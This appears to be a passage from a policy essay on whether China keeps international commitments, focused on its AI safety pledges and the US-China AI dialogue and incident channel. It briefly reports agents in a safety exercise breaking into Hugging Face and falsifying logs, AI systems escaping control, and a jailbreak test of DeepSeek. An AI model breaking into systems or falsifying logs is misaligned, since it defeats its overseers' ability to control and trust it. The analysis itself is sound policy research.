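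Kent's 1999 book on China and the UN human rights bodies divides compliance further, according to a review published by Human Rights in China, an advocacy group. She counts ratifying a treaty as compliance at the international level. At home, a state can comply de jure, by changing its laws, or de facto, by changing what officials do. She also distinguishes procedural compliance, such as submitting a report on time, from substantive compliance.

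These distinctions explain some apparent contradictions in the record. In Kent's terms, Zhou's favourable view of China's response to WTO rulings is mostly about de jure compliance, while Webster's criticism is about de facto compliance. For years China complied with the CFC-11 ban in law but not in practice. It may be doing the reverse with the test ban, since it has never ratified the treaty but has acknowledged no test since 1996.

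The five explanations also seem to apply at different levels. Reputation matters most when a state joins a treaty, because every government can see who has signed. A panel's ruling mainly affects published rules, since those are what a panel can read. Domestic interests matter most in everyday practice, where outsiders see least. If this is right, asking which explanation is best is partly the wrong question, because several can apply to the same promise.

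### What is specific to China

The day before the South China Sea award, the political scientist Graham Allison predicted in The Diplomat that China would ignore it, as any great power would. He wrote that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that it believed infringed its sovereignty or national security. His examples included American conduct over Nicaragua, Britain's marine reserve around the Chagos Islands, and Russia's seizure of the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise*.

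Allison is right about the immediate reactions, but the words "in its own view" make his claim hard to disprove, much as identifying a core interest only after a breach does. His cases also look different after a few years. Russia paid the Netherlands €2.7 million in 2019 to settle the *Arctic Sunrise* dispute. In 2025, after a further opinion from the International Court of Justice, Britain signed a treaty to hand the Chagos Islands to Mauritius and lease back the military base there. Both governments gave some ground, though neither fully complied. Ten years after the award against it, China still has its base on Mischief Reef.

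Scholars often call the United States exceptionalist because it takes its own distinctive line on international law. In *Universal Exceptionalism in International Law* (2011), Anu Bradford and Eric Posner argue more broadly that China and the European Union do so too, each favouring rules that reflect its values and interests and presenting them as universal. Ku similarly observes that both the Chinese and the American conceptions find some support in the law, and concludes that telling Beijing to comply with international law will not resolve many disputes between the two.

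The United States has also committed a breach that its central government did not choose. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had violated the consular rights of 51 Mexican prisoners. President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to the judgment, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that he could not compel them, and Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August.

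Selective compliance, hostility to verdicts and unruly local actors are therefore not peculiar to China, but its political system is, at least among the countries compared here. Kahler thinks the political system matters a great deal, because democracies have independent courts and campaign groups that press governments to keep their promises. Foot and Walter answer that such groups usually lost in the United States on the issues they studied. The evidence supports the narrower claim that China's system affects how soon anyone learns of a breach. Everyone could read the US Supreme Court's ruling on Medellín, whereas scientists had to find the CFC-11 from China in air samples taken abroad. The system also makes criticism of the Party a matter of regime survival, so promises about speech and elections are much harder for Beijing to keep than for an elected government.

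### Questions for judging a new commitment

The cases support a rough order in which to ask about a new Chinese promise:

1. Would keeping it weaken the Party's hold on power, or a territorial claim that Beijing was already defending? If so, legal form and foreign criticism are unlikely to save it once the conflict becomes acute.
2. How far would China have to depart from what it was going to do anyway? A shallow promise will probably hold, but keeping it says little about the next one.
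3. Who has to act? Central agencies can deliver much more reliably than thousands of firms or local officials who gain from a breach.
4. Would outsiders notice a breach and be able to show who was responsible? A third party with authority to rule on it helps here.
5. What could the other side do about a breach, and will it still be able to do it in five years?
6. Would China stand nearly alone if it refused or reneged, or would other major powers be doing the same?

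There is no separate question about whether the promise is legally binding, because China's record gives little sign that binding force matters unless someone enforces it. The first question comes first because no answer to a later question has yet outweighed a clear yes to it. The order of the last three questions is much less certain.

Twelve cases are too few to support a stronger conclusion. Even if each of the five explanations predicted only "keep" or "break", there would be 32 possible combinations of predictions, so at least 20 would have no case. The cases also share causes, and several involve the same American pressure. Scholars write more about disputes than about promises that China quietly kept, so the sample probably overstates breaches.

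The first question has the best support, but it rests mainly on Hong Kong and the South China Sea. If an analyst starts by treating every breach rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for such promises, seeing two out of two broken should raise the estimate to about 75%, with a 95% range from 29% to 99%. That calculation assumes the two cases are independent, but they may not be, because both happened within four years under the same leader.

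## China's AI pledges so far

China's main promises about dangerous AI date from 2023 or later, so there is little record yet. Some came from the government and some from Chinese AI companies. None is a binding agreement, and no court or panel has authority to judge whether anyone has kept them.

| Date | Promise | Who made it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Cooperate on the risks of advanced AI | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | Joint declaration |
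| May 2024 | Publish a safety framework | Zhipu and 15 foreign companies | Voluntary company commitments |
| November 2024 | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Xi and Biden | Separate official statements |
| December 2024 | Test models and disclose their limits | 17 Chinese companies | Voluntary industry commitments |
| September 2026 | Hold a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel | China and the United States | Separate lists of outcomes |
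| November 2026 | Keep humans involved in military decisions | Xi and Trump, by an American account | Spoken |

### Bletchley and Geneva

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and joined the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm, by accident or through deliberate misuse. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies to deal with them, though each country's policies could differ.

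China has done some of this. It nominated an expert to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the summit. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. But the declaration has no deadlines and requires no specific action, so an outsider would find it hard to show that China had broken it.

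China stayed out of the more specific agreements. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies to test new models before release. In May 2024, China attended the ministers' session of the next summit, in Seoul, but did not join the statement in which the other governments agreed to work on defining when a model's risks become severe.

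Biden and Xi had also agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun Chenghao (2026) calls the meeting "a cautious but meaningful step". The two sides issued no joint statement. Washington said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Beijing complained about American restrictions on its AI industry.

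China kept this promise, and anyone could confirm that the Geneva meeting took place. Xiao Qian (2026), a Tsinghua University scholar writing in Foreign Policy, points out that the two governments then held no official dialogue on AI for two years. Neither had publicly promised more than the first meeting.

### Nuclear decisions and military AI

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting included this statement, which China had not made publicly before. The two leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI.

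The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that warns of an incoming attack or recommends a response. A leader with only a few minutes to decide might rely almost entirely on such software while still formally making the decision.

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership could tell if China broke this promise. Nuclear command systems are among the secrets governments guard most closely, and the two leaders did not agree to any inspections. Even a launch would look the same from abroad whether a person or a program had ordered it. China has the same difficulty checking whether the United States keeps the promise.

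China has mostly declined to join multilateral pledges on military AI. It joined a general call to action on the responsible use of AI in the military at a 2023 summit in The Hague. At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. The blueprint included a provision on human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. China accepted a shorter version of that provision with Biden two months later, so it probably objected to the rest of the text or to the forum.

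China also did not sign the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States, which had endorsed the Seoul text, was not among them. China has not endorsed the separate declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It broke no promise by refusing, but other governments have no Chinese commitment to cite if they object to how its armed forces use AI.

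### What the companies promised

Zhipu, a Beijing company now known abroad as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below that level. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

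Zhipu missed the deadline for publishing a framework. By December 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind, and none was Chinese. Some Western signatories, such as the French company Mistral, were also missing from the list. Zhipu's pledge is still the clearest case of a Chinese AI commitment that its maker did not carry out on time. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check than the promise to publish a framework, because without a published limit nobody can tell when Zhipu has passed it.

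In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a trade body with close ties to the industry ministry. The companies promised to set up teams to manage safety risks, test their models by attacking them as a hostile user might (red-teaming), protect data and infrastructure, and disclose what their models can and cannot do.

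Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in January 2025 that these promises were similar in many ways to those Western companies had made. The main difference is that the Chinese text has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop if the risks are too high. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association published a revised version that added clauses on international cooperation and preventing risks from the most advanced models.

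There is little evidence on whether the companies have kept their commitments. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices. It gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek an F in July 2025 and a D in December. The grades measure companies against the institute's own criteria, not against the commitments the companies made. The institute acknowledged that its criteria favour public disclosure and self-regulation, which are less common among companies in China, where the state regulates AI more directly.

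In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. An agency of a rival government has reason to stress this gap, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so other researchers can repeat the test.

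This result does not show that DeepSeek broke its commitments. The company had promised to red-team its models, not to reach a particular score, and it published some safety test results in Nature that same month. A company that tests a model, finds it easy to misuse and releases it anyway could still claim to have kept that promise.

Outsiders can check whether a company has published something about a model's limits, but they generally can't see whether it has a working safety team or what that team found. The Chinese authorities can see more, because companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering chatbots to the public, though much of that assessment concerns political and other forbidden content. Xiao notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, have recently spoken in public about the importance of safety evaluation.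 Those remarks don't fulfil Zhipu's promise of a framework.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement a few days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides held the first round in the United States in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that it took place within the trade talks. He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads China's side of those talks, and US Treasury Secretary Bessent chaired it.

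The same people therefore lead the new dialogue and the talks on tariffs and rare earths. That gives the dialogue senior attention, but a quarrel over trade could easily interrupt it. China has suspended dialogues before to show displeasure. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing called off several military talks and suspended climate talks.

At the end of Xi's visit, each government published its own list of what the leaders had agreed on. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passages on AI. The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

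| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
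| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The names differ because Trump prefers "super intelligence", as he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese list contains no such agreement. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that the Foreign Ministry, when asked, said only that it "respects the US side's wording", neither confirming nor denying Trump's account.

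This matters little while both terms mean AI in general, which is how the Trump administration uses "SI". But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and no such system exists yet. If either government adopted that meaning, it could argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident". The two governments had a similar problem with soybean purchases, for which only Washington gave a figure.

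The lists do not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Earlier agreements between Washington and Moscow were much more specific. Their 1963 hotline agreement set out the cable route and the equipment at each end. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other at once of an accidental or unexplained incident that risked setting off a nuclear weapon.

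Bessent has since named possible subjects for the talks, including autonomous AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state report, also quotes him as saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither subject is on the Chinese list. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said Beijing was ready to keep talking but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

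### Did the November exchange take place?

Whether the two sides met again in November depends partly on what counts as an exchange. According to the Korea Times, the American text appeared to refer to Trump's next meeting with Xi, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. That meeting took place on 19 November and touched on AI. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

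A few sentences between presidents would be a modest way to meet the commitment, and the two governments seem to have planned more. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent's prediction that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which suggests that he saw the meeting and the dialogue as separate. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round and were preparing it through the trade talks. The date comes from this one report, and it is unclear whether officials met that day.

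United Daily News also reported that the two sides had agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter. A December meeting would be on time under that version but late under both published texts. The delay would be obvious but minor.

From public information, the incident channel did not appear to be working in mid-November. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries were still establishing it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not make clear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have settled these details in private.

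Governments can also leave an existing channel unused. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart by phone. Beijing declined, even though the two defence ministries already had a line between them.

It would be hard to show that China had failed to report an AI incident. If a Chinese system attacked computers in the United States, American investigators might trace it, as FireEye traced hackers before 2015. If a model escaped its controls inside a Chinese laboratory and did no damage abroad, Washington would probably learn of it only from an informant or its spies. Even then, China could say the event was not serious enough to report, since no published rule defines the threshold. China withheld information about the outbreak in Wuhan even though the rules on reporting disease outbreaks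 are more specific.

### A spoken agreement in Shenzhen

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, and he called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes him at length.

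Bessent described the agreement in three different ways in the same interview. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picked its own target would break the first version, but the last would allow a general to approve an operation and leave every later choice to machines.

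No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control of AI but does not mention military decisions. The remark is consistent with Bessent's description but does not confirm it. By contrast, China included the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons in its official account. As of 28 November, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the new agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

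Bessent could have reported Xi's words accurately and still given them more weight than Xi did. Or Beijing may accept the idea but prefer not to publish it. China's definition of autonomous weapons at UN talks in 2018 required, among other things, that no human could control or switch off the weapon once it had started. Very few weapons would fit that description. If Xi had something similar in mind, he could have agreed with Trump without giving up anything that the Chinese army plans to build.

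Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He said that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. An officer who approves each recommendation within seconds is at least formally involved in the decision. American commanders could come to rely on AI in the same way.

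Nobody could prove a breach of this agreement as it stands, because there is no agreed text to compare with China's conduct and the evidence would be inside military software and command records. The September lists offer one opportunity for the two governments to put something in writing. The Chinese list includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but the plan does not mention AI.

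## Which explanations each kind of AI pledge would bring into play

An AI risk pledge is a government's commitment to limit, test, report on or keep human control over dangerous uses or failures of AI. China's record on such pledges is too short to predict much from, but its record on other subjects suggests where problems would arise with each kind. The table's second column concerns core interests, the third legal form, the fourth and fifth power, the sixth reputation and the last domestic politics.

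| Pledge | Core interest touched | Realistic form | Gain from cheating | Chance of detection | Who would notice | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | State security, but the pledge suits the Party | Leaders' statement | Small, except perhaps in a crisis | Almost none | Probably nobody | Top leaders, missile forces |
| Incident notification | Only if a report would expose secrets or failures | Political agreement with a set threshold | Avoids embarrassment | High if harm crosses the border, otherwise low | Washington and other victims | Companies, regulators, local officials, army |
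| Testing before release | Little, unless foreigners do the testing | Exchange of methods | An earlier release | Fair for downloadable models, otherwise low | Researchers, foreign customers | A few dozen companies |
| Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors | State security, which the pledge protects | Matching national rules | Users and sales abroad | High for publication, low for theft or private sale | Washington, countries that use Chinese models | Companies, resellers |
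| Limits on training or pace | Development and state security | At most a vague statement | Very large | Low without inspections | Mainly Washington | Companies, local governments, army |

### Human control of nuclear use

Xi has strong reasons of his own to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The Party insists on absolute control of the armed forces, and an order to launch would come from the Central Military Commission, which he chairs. He has removed several commanders of the missile force since 2023, so he seems unlikely to hand launch decisions to software that force would run.

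The argument for automating retaliation is speed. A country with a small arsenal may fear that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on the launch order if that happened, although human officers still had to act on it. Pentagon reports say that China is moving towards launching on warning of an attack, which would leave its leaders only minutes to decide. But China's arsenal is also growing, and it has less reason to automate retaliation if more of its missiles would survive a first strike.

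The core-interest and domestic-politics explanations therefore both predict that China will keep this promise. Power and reputation matter much less, because nobody abroad could detect a breach. The promise also seems to have stayed in place after the American president who negotiated it left office. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as anyone knew, Trump had not rescinded the American side.

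Chris McGuire led American policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he calls the nuclear promise sensible but thinks it is probably "a class of one". He sees no other military capability in which either country would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

The agreement that Bessent described after Shenzhen, on human involvement in major military decisions, would prove McGuire wrong if both armies acted on it. Acting on it would be much harder than keeping the nuclear promise. Armies already use AI to recognise objects in drone images, analyse intelligence and assess threats, as Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Thousands of units would also have to comply, and they would lose some of the speed that the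 Chinese army wants from AI.

### Incident notification

Experts told VOA they expect the new US–China channel to deal mainly with accidents that do serious harm. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. VOA cited a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

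If an AI system escaped and caused damage in another country, the accident would look like an attack to that country. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an accident was not an attack. The government whose system had escaped would have good reason to call at once, since the other country would probably notice anyway and might retaliate. Beijing would have reason to stay silent if a Chinese model escaped inside a Chinese laboratory and harmed nobody abroad. Reporting the escape would embarrass the government and might reveal how advanced the laboratory was, while silence would probably do it no harm.

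China and the United States have set up several crisis channels since the 1990s. By April 2001, they had a secure line between their presidents and an agreement on military safety at sea. On 1 April, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed at a military airfield on the island.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), the American commander in the Pacific said China did not notify the United States. American officials had to contact Chinese ones to learn that the crew was safe. Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. An American officer first saw the crew about 60 hours after the landing,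 and China held all 24 of them for 11 days. The turning point seems to have been a letter from Secretary of State Colin Powell to a Chinese vice premier, sent through China's ambassador in Washington.

In 2008 the US and Chinese defence ministries added a telephone link. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), an Associated Press story, explains that one side uses it to request a call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. In March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea, the Americans called. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the US Navy's leadership. Officials spoke about 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, said Chinese staff would pick up for test calls and holiday greetings, but when the Americans raised anything sensitive,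 the staff promised to check with their leaders and did not call back.

After Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China called off military talks with the United States, including a planned call between regional commanders, annual defence policy talks and meetings under the agreement on safety at sea, according to its foreign ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The safety meetings were meant to prevent accidents, and China cancelled them just as it began large exercises around Taiwan. Neither the US defence secretary nor the top US general could reach his Chinese counterpart.

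The balloon incident of February 2023 shows a different problem, which is that the two governments may not agree on how serious an event is. *A Crisis in Communication*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, reports that American diplomats asked China about the balloon before the United States shot it down, and at first heard nothing. Beijing then shared information slowly, apparently because it did not consider the balloon a serious matter. The matter had become serious by the time the American defence secretary called, and China's Defence Ministry refused the call on the ground that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". Without an agreed definition of an AI incident, the two governments could easily disagree again about whether anything had happened that justified a call.

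China did use the link in the autumn of 2020, when its leaders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the American election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reassured his Chinese counterpart by phone. Freeman and McFarland conclude that China welcomes a call when it thinks American military action may be imminent. They add that unofficial contacts had helped by telling the Pentagon about China's worries beforehand.

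They offer several reasons why China so often does not answer hotline calls. Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage the United States to take risks near China's coast. Some Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to gain an advantage, which a quick call could spoil. Lower officials also have little room to act on their own and risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with foreigners, so nobody wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days.

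China's objection to endorsing American patrols should matter less for AI, because reporting a runaway program would not endorse them. Slow decisions would matter more, since software can spread much faster than a naval confrontation develops. Chinese officials also waited for clearance before telling the public about SARS and the Wuhan outbreak.

Chinese and US officers continue to meet between crises to discuss crisis communication. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which relays the Pentagon's account, calls the working group annual. But the two militaries set up the group in 2020, and a Chinese Defence Ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) called this its fourth meeting, so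 it has met less than once a year. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls the meeting the first, apparently confusing it with the first since Beijing announced in September that the two sides would speed up work on a memorandum about crises. Neither government's account mentions AI.

Judging by the record, China will probably set up the AI channel, attend meetings about it and answer test messages. It might well take a call about an American system loose in Chinese networks, as it took Milley's. It seems much less likely to volunteer that one of its own models has escaped, or to answer quickly during a quarrel over Taiwan.

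The channel's design could improve those odds a little. Freeman and McFarland relay a proposal from Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, for a text-only line that would let a junior official confirm receipt of a message without replying to it. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. A narrow reporting threshold would help too. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which China joined, requires countries to report releases of radiation that may cross a border and affect safety abroad. A similar rule for AI would leave out accidents confined to a laboratory, which China has most reason to keep quiet about.

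### Testing before release

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects from the dialogue would be a modest pledge. China could keep it by sending a few experts with a presentation. It would be hard to break, though either side could hold back its best tests, since a test of how well a model attacks computer networks, for example, reveals something about what its designers know about such attacks.

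The choice of negotiators could limit even this. McGuire says that at the 2024 talks in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, argues that Trump has now made a similar mistake by putting the Treasury in charge of the American side, because financial officials should not set technical norms for AI.

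A firmer pledge would bar companies from releasing a model until it had passed certain tests. A company that cheated would release its model earlier, perhaps by weeks, and avoid the cost of fixing a model that failed. Outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing if anyone could download the model, because they could run the same tests after release, much as American government testers did with DeepSeek's models in 2025.

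A useful pledge would need to name the tests and a pass mark, which DeepSeek's commitments do not. The WTO export-duty rules were similarly specific about which exports China could tax, and China complied mainly after a panel ruled on them. China would probably refuse to let a foreign body judge its most advanced models, but it might agree that each country should test its own models and publish the results for others to check.

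Beijing would find this pledge easier to enforce at home than most. Only a few dozen companies build models that would need such tests, and the authorities already register their chatbots. Companies that want foreign customers also have a commercial reason to do well on them. Local governments are a weaker point, because cities subsidise computing for local AI companies and want them to succeed. The most serious gap is that tests before release would not cover models that a company or the army uses internally and never releases.

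### Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors

If a terrorist group used an AI model to develop a biological weapon, the disease could spread to both countries. McGuire sees preventing this as a real shared interest and thinks that reducing the risk will eventually require cooperation with China. The Chinese government also worries about separatists and public disorder, which gives it further reason to keep such tools from small groups. Based on its core interests alone, China should want this pledge.

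Chinese companies might want such a pledge less. A company whose model runs only on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Several Chinese companies have won users abroad by publishing their weights, so a serious pledge would require them to give up part of that business whenever a model became dangerous enough. McGuire thinks Beijing's priorities in AI come mainly from fear of falling further behind the United States, not from fear of non-state groups. If he is right, Beijing will be reluctant to make its companies give up that business.

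Negotiators would also have to define a dangerous model. The M-11 missile posed the same problem in 1994, because its range depended on the warhead it carried. A model can refuse dangerous requests at release but answer them after a user retrains it, so the pledge would have to cover what users could make the model do, not only how it behaves before then.

China's export record also suggests how compliance with an AI pledge might break down. The Chinese state stopped transferring complete missile systems, but private traders kept selling parts. Beijing could probably stop the leading AI companies from publishing a particular model, since there are few such companies and everyone can see when a model is published. It would have much more trouble stopping an employee from selling a copy or a hacker from stealing one. Other governments might not learn of a theft for months, and they would struggle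 to establish whether Beijing had been careless.

China's concern for its reputation could discourage it from making the pledge as well as encourage it. Free Chinese models are popular in poorer countries, whose support China values at the UN, and a ban on publishing the best ones might look like an attempt by rich countries to keep AI to themselves. China made the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it joined. It would be more willing to make the pledge if American and European companies accepted the same rule, and it would have a good argument for insisting on this, because terrorists could still download other countries' models if the ban covered only Chinese ones.

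### Limits on training or pace

A limit on training would cap the computing power a company may use to build a model, and a limit on pace would make companies wait between generations of models. Neither government is offering either limit. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report based on Reuters.

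Such a limit would conflict with the right to development, which Xi calls a red line, and with China's plans for self-reliance in technology. Nearly everyone who builds or uses advanced AI would have to comply, including the army, which would be unlikely to welcome inspectors. Explanations based on interests and on domestic politics therefore predict refusal. The debate is about what could lead China to agree and whether it would then keep its word.

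McGuire, writing before the Beijing summit in May 2026, thinks China would accept and keep limits on AI only if the American lead grew. He considers China's record on arms control poor, and he notes that prominent Chinese military strategists blame Soviet concessions in arms control talks for part of the Soviet Union's decline. He put the American lead in AI at eight months, which Beijing believes it can close. China would make only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies that year, so he estimated that much stricter export controls could stretch the lead to 18 or 24 months. If China were that far behind, he argues, it would want limits on American AI badly enough to accept some itself, and it would comply for fear that the United States, with its better models, would catch and punish it.

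The arms control record supports part of this. China restrained its missile exports largely when Washington was threatening or lifting sanctions. But McGuire's verdict is too harsh when applied to the nuclear test ban, because China has acknowledged no test since 1996.

McGuire's remedy also shares a weakness with the Phase One trade deal, under which China faced most of the tariffs whether or not it met its targets. If the United States cut off every advanced chip before negotiations began, it could no longer threaten to do so afterwards. It could promise to restore some sales, but restoring them would shrink the lead he relies on. He does not explain what other reprisals American models would make possible.

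Chips may also be losing some of their value as leverage. Udinmwen quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese companies have placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best processor that American licences allow them to buy, while China builds its own, though Bessent thinks they are many years behind. Washington announced new curbs days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In its account of the meeting, China still promised more cooperation on AI. This suggests that pressure need not end the talks, but there is no sign yet that it has won a concession on safety.

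Others draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts, because the country that is behind has the most to gain from cheating. If both countries slow down equally, the gap between them stays the same, and only the one behind can improve its position by secretly continuing. The 1922 naval treaty is a fair precedent. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each, and Japan was the one that withdrew.

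The compliance condition shows where the two views differ. With δ at 0.9, a one-in-ten chance of detection, and a gain and a penalty of 1 each per period, China would cheat, because the expected penalty is only 0.9. If a wider American lead tripled the penalty but only doubled the gain, the expected penalty would be 2.7 against a gain of 2, and China would comply, as McGuire expects. If the lead tripled the gain but only doubled the penalty, the expected penalty would be 1.8 against a gain of 3, and China would cheat. Nobody has good evidence about whether the gain or the penalty would grow faster.

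China's incentives also depend on the type of limit. A ceiling on training set above what China can yet build would require nothing of it until it caught up, so it would have reason to sign and no need to cheat. The United States would have to stop first, which is presumably why it would refuse. A limit on the pace of development would have the opposite effect and suit the United States, as the leader, much better. China accepted a lasting disadvantage when it signed the nuclear test ban, but almost every other government was pressing it to sign, and no such majority is pressing for limits on AI.

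A third view is that if a system that escaped human control would hurt the country that built it as much as any other, nobody gains by building one in secret, and even weak detection might be enough to keep countries to a pledge. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements that support this view. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

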